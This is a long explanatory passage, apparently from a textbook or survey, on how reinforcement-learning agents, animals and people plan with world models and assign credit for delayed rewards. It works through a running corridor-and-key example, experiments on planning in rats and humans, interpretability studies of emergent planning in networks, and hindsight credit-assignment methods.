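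With γ = 1, the row for taking the key contains a 1 for each of the ten later states with the key and a 0 for each state without it. The rewards in those ten states add up to 14.5, and subtracting 1 for taking the key gives a value of 13.5. If the prize disappears, the agent changes one reward from 10 to 0 and uses the same row to get a new value of 3.5, without simulating any steps.

But suppose the prize stays and a guard at step 5 starts taking keys away. The row for taking the key still lists reaching the door with the key as certain, and the table has no entry for the individual step that changed. So the agent has to walk the new route and let the correction spread back to earlier steps.

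The table below shows the number of runs in which each agent takes a useless key if it sees the change before setting out. The counts apply to one-step updates with a learning rate of 1, no imagined practice, and no random payments.

| What the agent stores | Prize removed | Guard takes keys at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 11 | 6 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 6 |
| World model, with planning | 0 | 0 |

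Psychologists use changes like these to test whether animals plan. The successor representation can also fail after a change in reward, because its table reflects the agent's old policy. If the corridor ended in two doors and the agent had always used the left one, the table would show no route from the key to the right door. If the prize were then moved behind the right door, the key would look worthless until the agent learned to turn right.

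### Small errors over many steps

A planner feeds each prediction into the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose a corridor model has a 1% chance at each step of wrongly predicting that the key is lost. Over the ten steps to the door, it keeps the key in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its simulated runs, so the predicted prize averages 9.0 and the agent still takes the key. If the door were 100 steps away, the model would keep the key in only 37% of runs. Beyond 229 steps, the predicted prize would be worth less than what the agent gives up for the key, so the agent would leave the key behind even though taking it still gains 9. With a 5% chance of error per step, this happens beyond 44 steps.

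Errors in a quantity such as position can also grow by themselves. If each step adds an error of up to ε and multiplies the existing error by up to $L$, the total after $H$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and $L$ = 1.1, the total error is at most 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If $L$ is 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, because earlier errors shrink at each step. How hard it is to look far ahead therefore depends on the environment as well as the model.

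*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment on models that predict events in text. Researchers inserted a false fact into the predicted state. Models that fed their predictions back in as input carried the error forward, while its effect faded in models that reasoned directly from the starting state to the distant one. The direct models were also more accurate over long spans.

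A model that is accurate for one step may therefore be a poor guide to a distant goal. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model, whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven, on a task of moving between two rooms. The more accurate versions planned better over short distances, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions over the longer distance. The result comes from one task and one planning method, but it is a good reason not to choose a model by its one-step error.

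### Plans that exploit mistakes, and what planning costs

When an agent uses a flawed model to choose the plan with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose one whose value is overestimated, and the overestimate grows as the agent compares more plans. Suppose 100 plans are all really worth 5, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 8.9, but the chosen plan will still earn 5.

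Errors in a model can make a worse plan look better. If a corridor model wrongly predicts that kicking the door opens it, leaving the key and kicking the door looks worth 14.5, more than the 13.5 for taking the key. An agent in the real corridor discovers the mistake on its first kick and corrects the model. An agent that learns only from recordings may never discover it. Dreamer 4 reduces this risk by penalising its policy for moving too far from the recorded human behaviour. It also learns its predictions from ordinary play, because a model trained mainly on successful episodes would predict success too often.

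Sometimes a world model isn't accurate enough to train a policy. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a study of robots that learn one task after another, trains some policies on a world model's imagined rewards. It uses another model, judged too inaccurate for this, only to rehearse old tasks.

Planning with a world model also takes computation. An agent that plans at every decision repeats that computation each time, whereas Dreamer does most of it during training. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested agents that operate computer programs, including a planner called WebDreamer. Before each action, WebDreamer evaluated three candidates, simulating three futures for each and scoring every future ten times, for a total of 90 scores. The agents gained little from a world model when they also had tutorials for the task. This is plausible, since a tutorial already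 lists the steps that lead to the goal. In the WebDreamer test, the same language model proposed the actions and predicted their effects, so the predictions could add little new information.

### Shorter, simpler and coarser predictions

The simplest way to limit compounding error is to imagine fewer steps. Model-based policy optimization starts short imagined runs from many states the agent has visited, where the model is most likely to be right. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 16-step run has an 85% chance of containing no error. Other methods train several models and trust a prediction less when their predictions differ. But short runs can end before the reward arrives, so the agent still has to learn the value of the state where each run ends, which introduces bias and spreads credit slowly.

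Another option is to model only what matters for decisions. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same result when the agent looks one step ahead. For every policy π and function $v$ in the set, the quantity

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

must be the same under both models. In the corridor, walking on from step 5 with the key leads to step 6, where the value is 12. A false model might predict that the agent stays at step 5 half the time and jumps to step 7 otherwise. The values there are 12.5 and 11.5, which also average 12, so for this value function the false model is as good as the true one. If the agent later receives a special reward for reaching step 6, the two models no longer agree. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as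 one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains.

They also proved that when a model of limited size is trained to predict states as accurately as possible, the result may not be an equivalent model, even if the limited model could have represented one. Murphy explains that this happens in practice because a model that has to reproduce images may use its limited capacity on the background and neglect a small object that matters, such as a key.

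However, a model that leaves out everything irrelevant to current rewards may be useless when the rewards change, which is when a world model should help most. Late and rare rewards also give the model little to learn from. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals in DreamerV3 and found that its performance depended mostly on reconstructing images, and much less on predicting rewards and values. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, gained most from also being trained to predict its own next hidden state. For delayed rewards, this evidence favours models that learn about the environment from more than its rewards.

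An agent can also predict in larger steps. In the corridor, it could treat "walk to the door" as one action and plan with three predictions: take the key, walk to the door, open it. If the model predicts the whole walk correctly more than 91% of the time, it does better than nine predictions with a 1% error each. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) lists planning at several levels and predicting whole skills among recent ways to reduce this drift. However, the agent has to learn which stretches of behaviour to treat as one action, and it loses the detail inside them. If a guard starts taking keys at step 5, a model that jumps from the start of the walk to the door can't represent the guard separately, so the agent has to relearn the result of the whole walk.

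## How to tell whether an agent uses a model of the consequences

An agent that always takes the key may be working out what the key is for, or it may be repeating a choice with a high stored value. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as nothing changes. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing a distant consequence of the action and letting the agent learn about the change without repeating the action. If the agent then chooses differently at the start, it must have some way of connecting that choice with the consequence.

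### Changing the far end of the corridor

Suppose an agent has taken the key hundreds of times and its values are accurate. The experimenter now changes the door's reward to −10 for an agent with the key. Before the next full run, the experimenter places the agent in front of the door several times with the key in its bag, until it has learned the new reward. Then the agent starts again from step 0.

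The average total is now −1 + 4.5 − 10 = −6.5 with the key and 4.5 without it. A planner skips the key on the first run. A one-step TD learner has corrected its value only for the state at the door. As when the prize disappeared, it keeps taking the key while the correction spreads back to earlier states, and each time it gets 11 less than it would have without the key. If we ignore the random payments, it takes the key ten more times with a learning rate of 1 and 93 more times with a learning rate of 0.1.

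Only the first choice after the change is good evidence. A Monte Carlo learner with a learning rate of 1 corrects its value for the key after just one bad run, so by the second run it looks like a planner. Experimenters therefore usually test animals in extinction, where the action no longer produces anything, so the animal can't learn about the new outcome during the test.

An agent can also pass without planning step by step. An agent with a successor representation, for example, skips the key at once because only a reward has changed. An agent with a good model can also fail, either because it missed the change or because it doesn't mind losing 10. Both kinds of result complicate the experiments with animals and people.

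### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. These rats made many wrong turns until the food appeared, but soon afterwards they did as well as the rats that had found food from the start.

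Tolman called this latent learning because the rats had learned the layout without showing it. He argued that they had formed a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places connect. A learner that learned only from food rewards would have learned nothing in the first ten days, and should then have needed as long as a new rat to learn the maze.

However, *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reproduced latent learning without step-by-step planning. The simulated agents used neural networks to learn a successor representation. They spent 50 trials in an empty maze or an open grid, then 50 with a reward at the goal, and they reached the goal sooner than agents without the earlier trials.

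The simulations also fit a finding that a simple map account doesn't explain. In an experiment by Karn and Munn that Menezes and colleagues review, some rats explored an empty maze until they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for just as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they happened to be. The first group later learned the route to food faster, though both groups did better than rats that hadn't explored. A successor representation would produce this difference because it reflects the routes an agent took while exploring. If exploration usually ended at the future goal, the representation's table already lists the goal as a likely destination.

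This doesn't rule out planning, since a rat may have a more accurate map of the places it visits most. A simpler possibility is that rats like being taken out of a maze. Removal at the goal would then be a small reward, and ordinary stored values could give those rats an early advantage.

### Making the food unattractive

Outcome devaluation avoids this problem by changing the reward after the animal has learned the action. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then let some rats eat pellets and made them ill with injections of lithium chloride, until those rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. In a test without pellets, the rats that associated pellets with illness pressed the lever less than the others. Pressing had never made them ill, so the illness must have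 reduced pressing through their knowledge of what pressing produced.

These rats might simply have become less willing to work for anything. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version of the experiment that controls for this. A rat learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of pellet, and the experimenter devalues only one flavour. Lower motivation should reduce pressing on both levers, so a rat that now prefers the lever for the other flavour must connect each lever with its own food.

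Practice can make animals less sensitive to devaluation. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Many researchers have taken such results as evidence that control shifts from a model to stored values or habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that other animal experiments have not always found the effect.

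A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its food reward has become less valuable might have a model in which the reward's value is out of date. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were then tested when less hungry. They pressed just as much as before unless they had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry. Without that experience, a rat may not know that the pellets are less enjoyable when it isn't hungry. How much the experience reduced pressing depended on how long the rats had trained.

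To check that the food has lost its value, experimenters can add a second test in which pressing produces food again. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, but pressed less when pressing delivered pellets again. The pellets had lost value, but this affected pressing only once the rats experienced pressing and pellets together, as expected of a learner with stored values.

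Experimenters have had much more trouble producing such habits in people. Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days did not. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reports five unsuccessful attempts to produce habits in the laboratory.

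In two of the later studies, most people didn't press less even after only one day of training. The researchers concluded that their task produced habits very quickly. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who feels full may keep pressing to earn a snack for later.

They tested this with 107 students, using money instead of food. After one or three days of training, one of the outcomes changed from a gain to a loss. Most students adjusted their responses, and the amount of training made no difference. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed data from the two earlier studies, they again found more habit-like behaviour among people for whom the devaluation had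 worked poorly.

This is good evidence against habits after a single day, but people may still form habits that these tests miss. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people acted out of habit when they had to respond quickly but took the changed outcome into account when they had more time. A person can evidently have both a stored response and the knowledge needed to override it, and the time available affects which one an experimenter sees.

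### The two-step task

Devaluation changes a reward once, but in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), rewards changed throughout the experiment, so each person made many informative choices.

In this two-step task, a person begins each trial by choosing between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to screen *a* 70% of the time and to screen *b* 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On either screen, the person chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances change slowly, so the person has to keep learning them.

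The rare transitions make the test possible. Suppose both screens seem to be worth 0.5. A person chooses A, lands on screen *b* by an unlikely transition, and wins. This raises the estimated value of screen *b* to 0.6. A planner then computes

$$Q(A)=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53,\qquad Q(B)=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.6=0.57,$$

and switches to B, which usually leads to screen *b*. A model-free learner that credits the win to its first choice becomes more likely to choose A again. If the win had followed a common transition, both would become more likely to repeat their choice.

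The choices of 17 people over 201 trials showed both patterns. Winning generally made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so after a rare transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% on model-based values and 61% on model-free values.

They also scanned people's brains during the task. Signals in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, although researchers had usually attributed these signals to model-free TD errors. The model-based influence on the signals was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. This is evidence against a completely separate model-free system, but a scan can't show which signals caused the choices.

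### How each kind of agent can look like the other

The main objection to the two-step task is that an agent can learn the planner's pattern of choices without planning. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that remembers which screen it saw on the previous trial and whether it won there. With enough practice, it learns simple rules, such as choosing B after a win on screen *b*. Each rule is a stored preference for a particular situation, and the agent never uses the fact that B usually leads to screen *b*.

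Another of their agents keeps a belief about which screen currently gives more reward and has learned which symbol to choose for each belief. It also behaves very much like a planner. Both agents choose in a model-free way, but their state is richer than that of the simple learner that Daw and colleagues compared with a planner.

The same trick works in the corridor. Suppose the door alternates between giving a reward of 10 for many runs and −10 for many runs. An agent that remembers the last reward it saw at the door can store a high value for taking the key after a 10 and a low value for taking it after a −10. When a trainer shows it that the reward is now −10, it skips the key at once, without using a model. The test therefore works only if the agent has not already learned how to respond to that kind of change.

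This objection is probably more serious for animals, which often train for thousands of trials, than for people who complete 201 trials after hearing how the task works. Experimenters can address it by also changing the transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A fixed rule such as choosing B after a win on screen *b* no longer works, because B is then sometimes the wrong choice. An agent could still learn separate rules for each arrangement, but it would also have to work out which arrangement currently applies.

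Even a simple model-free agent can look like a planner under some conditions. Akam and colleagues simulated a shorter task in which one screen paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the two probabilities swapping periodically. An agent that ignored transitions still seemed to respond to them. When it already strongly preferred the better symbol, common transitions usually led to wins and rare ones to losses, and it repeated its choice in both cases because of that preference. In the standard analysis, this looks like planning unless the analysis also accounts for whether the choice was correct. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that other small changes in design can cause similar mistakes.

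The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free learner on 55.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the shorter task, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. A person who rarely plans in the original task may be able to plan but see no benefit in doing so.

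Planners can also look model-free if they misunderstand the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated agents that always planned but had wrong beliefs. One kind believed that choosing a particular first symbol brought bad luck on the next screen. The standard analysis wrongly classified these agents as partly model-free.

They then gave people the same task as a story about magic carpets or spaceships, which provided a reason for the rare transitions. The median model-based weight was 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people. They later wrote that they had meant the story only to clear up confusion, so they were surprised when it removed all evidence of model-free learning. They published the full results in 2020.

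Other researchers repeated the magic-carpet version with 59 people and again found a mixture of strategies, even after excluding people who had misunderstood the story, so it is uncertain whether better instructions can remove model-free influence completely. It is much clearer that instructions matter. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) first gave people a similar task without explaining its structure. Their early choices were model-free, and only a minority became model-based with experience. Explaining the structure strongly increased model-based control. A person's score on the two-step task therefore depends partly on what the experimenter told them, and is poor evidence of a fixed tendency to plan.

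### Changed rewards and changed routes

In the standard two-step task, the rewards change but the transitions do not. An agent with a successor representation can adapt to changing rewards, so success on the task can't distinguish it from an agent that uses full planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues more generally that TD learning can produce choices that seem model-based when it uses such a representation.

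Changing the route distinguishes the two, as the guard at step 5 did in the corridor. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to test people.

In the first experiment, 58 people watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures, with either the final rewards swapped or the second pictures leading to each other's endings. Finally, they said which starting picture they preferred. Either change made the starting picture that had been worse the better one, but nobody had seen a full sequence since the change.

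| How the person evaluates a start | After rewards swap | After routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | No adjustment | No adjustment |
| Successor representation | Full adjustment | No adjustment |
| Planning with a world model | Full adjustment | Full adjustment |

People adjusted after both changes, but they adjusted significantly less and took longer to answer after the routes swapped. None of the three strategies predicts this result by itself. A mixture of planning and a successor representation fits well, and the slower answers may mean that people plan more when their stored predictions are no longer correct.

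The second experiment tested whether people simply find a new reward easier to learn than a new route. In it, 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle and faced a third kind of change, in which a large reward appeared in a room they could already reach but had learned to avoid. Only a reward had changed, but a successor representation would still reflect the old route, as with the corridor's two doors. People adjusted about as poorly as they did after a change in the available routes, and worse than after an ordinary change in reward.

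So the difference can't come only from trouble learning routes. The difference also doesn't establish how the brain combines the two strategies, because people might adjust partially either by planning when they make the choice or by using a model beforehand to update their stored predictions, as a Dyna agent does.

### Planning inside a network that has no separate model

Researchers who test a rat or a person have to infer the computation mostly from behaviour, but with an artificial network they can also read and change the internal activity.

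*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no world model and no search procedure. Its three-layer recurrent network updates its internal activity three times before each move. The agent trained for 250 million steps.

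Bush and colleagues first tested whether the network's activity contained information about the future. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of that activity, to predict from which direction the agent would next enter each square, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Because a probe might predict the likely moves from the board alone, they also trained similar probes that were given only the board. The probes that used the network's activity did far better.

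Across a whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends at once, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its internal activity predicted its later moves better with each update. This suggests the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

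Decoding shows that activity contains some information, but the agent may not use it. A network in the corridor might record the colour of the door and ignore it when choosing whether to take the key. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent acts differently.

Each probe has learned a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "down" or "never". Bush and colleagues added this vector to the activity $g$ at a chosen square:

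$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, then checked whether the agent solved the puzzle by the long route instead. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

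| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vector | Agent's route: random vector | Box's route: probe vector | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave very uneven results, but in every case the probe vectors worked much better on average. This is strong evidence that the agent's predicted routes help determine where it goes. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the internal plan also changed to fit the new route.

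The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. The interventions test whether a plan affects action, but the evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples in which the agent abandons a bad route. The agent also revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, which is some further evidence and is close to the corridor test with a changed route. But the agent could see those walls. If boxes began to slide two squares at a time, it could not see that change on the board and might well need more training.

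In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues also found signs of looking ahead in another network, which plays chess without searching through possible continuations. In some positions, the network's activity represented a good move two turns later, and interfering with that activity affected its current move. Bush and colleagues point out that this work did not examine whether the network could plan more generally.

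Anthropic, an AI company, reported a similar result for one of its language models in 2025. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often represented a possible final word before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" in one couplet, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. The model had selected a final word in advance and written the line to reach it, although its basic training was to predict one token at a time. Choosing a rhyme involves no delayed reward from an environment, so this is simpler than planning a route in Sokoban.

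These networks show that an agent can learn to plan even if nobody builds a planner into it. DreamerV3, by contrast, learns its policy inside a world model but acts without search. If a researcher changed the door's reward to −10 in the world model and allowed no further imagined practice, the actor would go on taking the key. Researchers therefore can't tell from how an agent learned how it makes its choices, and they have to test the trained agent.

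## Working out afterwards which action earned the reward

A planner predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. An agent can also look back over a run after receiving the reward of 10 at the door and infer which of its actions earned the reward.

Suppose the agent often whistles at step 1 after taking the key, and rarely whistles otherwise. An eligibility trace gives the most credit to the last action before the door, because that action is closest in time. A learner that looks for correlations credits both the key and the whistle, because rewarded runs usually include both. But only the key helped cause the reward, since the agent would have received it without whistling but not without the key.

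### The hindsight coefficient

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, accept that time is a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect, but they argue that a learner can do better by estimating relevance directly. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* in some state, and let *p*(*a* | outcome) be the probability that it took that action, given what happened later. Their method, hindsight credit assignment (HCA), multiplies each later reward by

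$$c(a)=\frac{p(a\mid \text{outcome})}{\pi(a)}-1.$$

If the outcome gives no information about the action, the two probabilities are equal and the coefficient is 0. It is positive if the action made the outcome more likely and negative if the action made it less likely.

Suppose the agent takes the key half the time, and the door gives a reward of 10 only in runs where it has the key. For that reward, the coefficient is 1/0.5 − 1 = +1 for taking the key and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for skipping it. A random reward at step 5 is equally likely with and without the key, so its coefficient is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0 and it drops out of the calculation.

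The action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, is then

$$A(a)=r(a)-\bar r+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k c_k(a)\,r_k\right],$$

where $r(a)$ is the immediate reward for the action and $\bar r$ is the average immediate reward under the policy. Taking the key costs 1, against an average cost of 0.5, so it starts at −0.5. The door pays 10 in half of the runs, which adds 5 on average. The advantage of taking the key is therefore 4.5 and that of skipping it is −4.5, which gives the correct gap of 9.

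With 900 random rewards in the corridor, a Monte Carlo learner needed about 22 runs of each kind before this gap reached two standard errors. A learner that already has the right coefficients needs about five runs in total, even with 90,000 random rewards. It can also use each run to judge both actions, including the one it didn't take.

The agent first has to learn the coefficients. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a network takes the present state and a later one and predicts which action the agent took. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect this to be easier than learning a world model, because there are usually far fewer actions than possible states. But the 2021 paper lists learning the probabilities from limited data as an open problem.

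One of Harutyunyan and colleagues' tests closely resembles the corridor. The agent makes a choice, passes through states that look identical, and learns only at the end whether it chose well. An agent that learned from its own predictions in the middle states failed. Monte Carlo learning succeeded but got worse as the experimenters added noise to the rewards along the way, and HCA handled the noise best. The test problems were very small, and the researchers left larger ones to future work.

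### Which outcome to look back from

The version of HCA that did best in that test uses the later state as the outcome, rather than the later reward. This works when the middle states look alike. But if the agent can see the key in its hand at step 5, that state reveals what it did at step 0. The coefficient for taking the key is then +1 at every later step, and all the random rewards are again credited to taking the key. The errors cancel on average, but with 900 random rewards, one run's estimate of the gap between taking and skipping has a standard deviation of about 910, compared with 10 if the random rewards dropped out of the estimate.

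Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, fix this with counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which measures how much an action contributed to the reward itself. Seeing a key at step 5 no longer matters, because a random reward of 1 is just as likely without it. On tasks small enough to calculate the correct update exactly, COCOA's updates had less bias and less noise than HCA's.

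But a reward's size may not be enough to identify it. If opening the door gave a reward of only 1, as many other steps do, the learner would have to share the key's credit among all the rewards of 1, each with a coefficient of +0.1, and some of the noise would return. COCOA can therefore use a learned description of the rewarding event, such as "the door opened". *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) agrees that this reduces HCA's false credit but notes that COCOA needs a learned model to do so.

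Another approach is to use hindsight to remove luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* includes a task where the luck of getting good or bad apples hides the small effect of taking a key. If the learner finds out after a run that the apples were good, it can compare that run's total reward with the totals from other runs with good apples, which makes the key's effect visible. The information it uses must not reveal whether the agent took the key, or the comparison would remove the key's effect too.

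### Moving the reward to an earlier step

A learner can also move a late reward to earlier steps instead of weighting it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) trains a recurrent network on completed runs to predict, at every step, the run's total reward. Each step then receives the change in that prediction as its new reward.

Suppose the agent receives all the corridor's rewards as a single total at the end. If the agent takes the key half the time, the network predicts 9 before the choice, 13.5 after the agent takes the key and 4.5 after the agent skips it. Taking the key therefore earns +4.5 immediately, and skipping it earns −4.5. Each later random reward moves the prediction up or down by 0.5, and the door doesn't change it, because the prediction already accounted for the 10.

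These changes resemble TD errors, but the network learns directly from the totals of whole runs, so the door's reward doesn't have to travel back one state at a time. RUDDER also adds any remaining prediction error to the reward at the end of the run, which keeps each run's total the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the best policies therefore stay the same, even if the predictions are poor. The proof assumes that later rewards count in full. With γ = 0.5, skipping the key is the better choice in the original corridor, but moving the door's reward of 10 to step 0 would make taking the key look better.

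The network could also learn to look for the key in the agent's bag at step 9 and ignore the moment the agent picked it up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. To prevent it, they give the network the changes between successive steps, so the key appears in the input only when the agent picks it up.

In one test of RUDDER, the right first two moves brought an immediate reward of -50 and a reward of 150 at the end of a 20-move run, while any other opening brought an immediate reward of 50. RUDDER learned the right opening much faster than the TD methods, and its lead grew with the delay. Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. The same learner finished with a higher score with RUDDER than without it in 29 games and a lower score in 23. The clearest gains came in four games that the researchers picked out for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the average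 score rose from 56 to 192. These are good results for long delays, but they come from only three training runs per game, and RUDDER seems to add little when rewards arrive promptly.

Temporal value transport, the method in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, uses the agent's memory to find which earlier step to credit. The agent stores what it experiences and can attend to old memories when it makes a decision. If it attends strongly to the memory of step 0 when it reaches the door, the algorithm adds the value the agent predicts at the door directly to the reward for step 0, skipping the steps in between. With this method, agents learned to pick up the key in the key-to-door task, while agents with the same memory but no transport did not.

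Attention shows what the agent found useful to recall, which may not be what earned the reward. Suppose the agent receives 10 at the door whether or not it has the key, but recalls step 0 only if it picked something up then. Taking the key is then credited with an extra 10 and skipping it is not, so the agent learns to give up reward for a useless key. Harutyunyan and colleagues call the method biased for this kind of reason, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that it may change which policy is best.

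### Hidden causes, and actions the agent always takes

All of these methods learn from what tended to happen together, so a hidden common cause can mislead them. Suppose a learner studies recordings of another agent in a changed corridor, where the door gives a reward of 10 whenever a light at the entrance is on, whether or not the agent has the key. The light is on in half of the runs. The other agent can see the light, and takes the key in 90% of runs when it is on and 10% when it is off. The recordings don't show the light.

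That agent took the key in half of all runs, but in 90% of the runs where the door gave a reward. The hindsight coefficient is therefore 0.9/0.5 − 1 = +0.8. This makes taking the key look worth 7 more than skipping it, although its only effect is to reduce the agent's reward by 1. Statisticians call this confounding. If the recordings included the light, the coefficient would be 0, because the door's reward would give no further information about whether the agent took the key.

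The opposite error affects an action that matters but never varies. If the agent always takes the key, *p*(*a* | outcome) and π(*a*) are both 1, so the coefficient is 0 and the key gets no credit for the 10 it brings. Even if the agent takes the key only 90% of the time, the coefficient is just +0.11. RUDDER has the same problem, since its network would predict 13.5 from the start.

This does no harm as long as taking the key is the best choice, because the policy has nothing to improve. But if the penalty for taking the key rises to 12, the agent should stop taking it, yet the credit it assigns to the key is still zero. To discover that it should stop, the agent has to skip the key occasionally or use a world model.

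In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) make the comparison explicit by replacing some of the actions in a run with actions from a baseline policy, working out how the run would have gone, and dividing the difference in the result among the actions. The altered run keeps the same random outcomes as the real one wherever the two match. An action's credit depends on the baseline. If the agent always takes a key, taking it gets no credit when the baseline is the agent's own policy, but a good deal when the baseline decides at random whether to take it. The method still needs a simulator or a model to work out what would have happened without the key.

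They also built a test that separates skill from luck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On one, its last action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0, and on the other, a coin toss decides. The last action deserves no credit when the agent wins the coin toss. Of the methods they compared, only their own and the ordinary advantage function gave it none. They also want the first action to get more credit on the skill branch. This is more debatable, because the skill branch is better only for an agent that can learn the right last action. An agent that acts at random wins half the time on either branch.

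Zhang shows that a record of actions and rewards may not reveal which action is better. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the reward is always 1. In one world, the first action always earns 1, while the second would have earned 0 whenever the agent took the first. In another, the roles are reversed. Both worlds produce identical records, but the first action is better by 1/2 on average in one and worse by 1/2 in the other. No method that uses only the records can tell which world is the true one.

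According to Zhang, a learner can measure an action's effect by restoring the exact situation before it and trying both options. To get the same answer from records, it needs data on everything that affected both the action and the result, as well as cases of both options. The light breaks the first condition, and the key breaks the second because the agent always takes it, so the records have no cases of leaving it.

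### Looking back from a reward in animals

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals also learn backwards. In their model, a reward prompts the animal to compare how often a cue came before the reward with how often the cue occurs anyway. In a simplified form, this is *p*(cue | reward) − *p*(cue), the same difference that HCA divides by π(*a*) to get its coefficient. Bayes' rule then turns it into a prediction:

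$$p(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue})-p(\text{reward})=\big[p(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward})-p(\text{cue})\big]\,\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}.$$

On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at unpredictable times while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The response to each drop grew with experience, as their model predicted. In a standard TD model it should not grow, because a mouse gradually comes to expect some sugar in that place.

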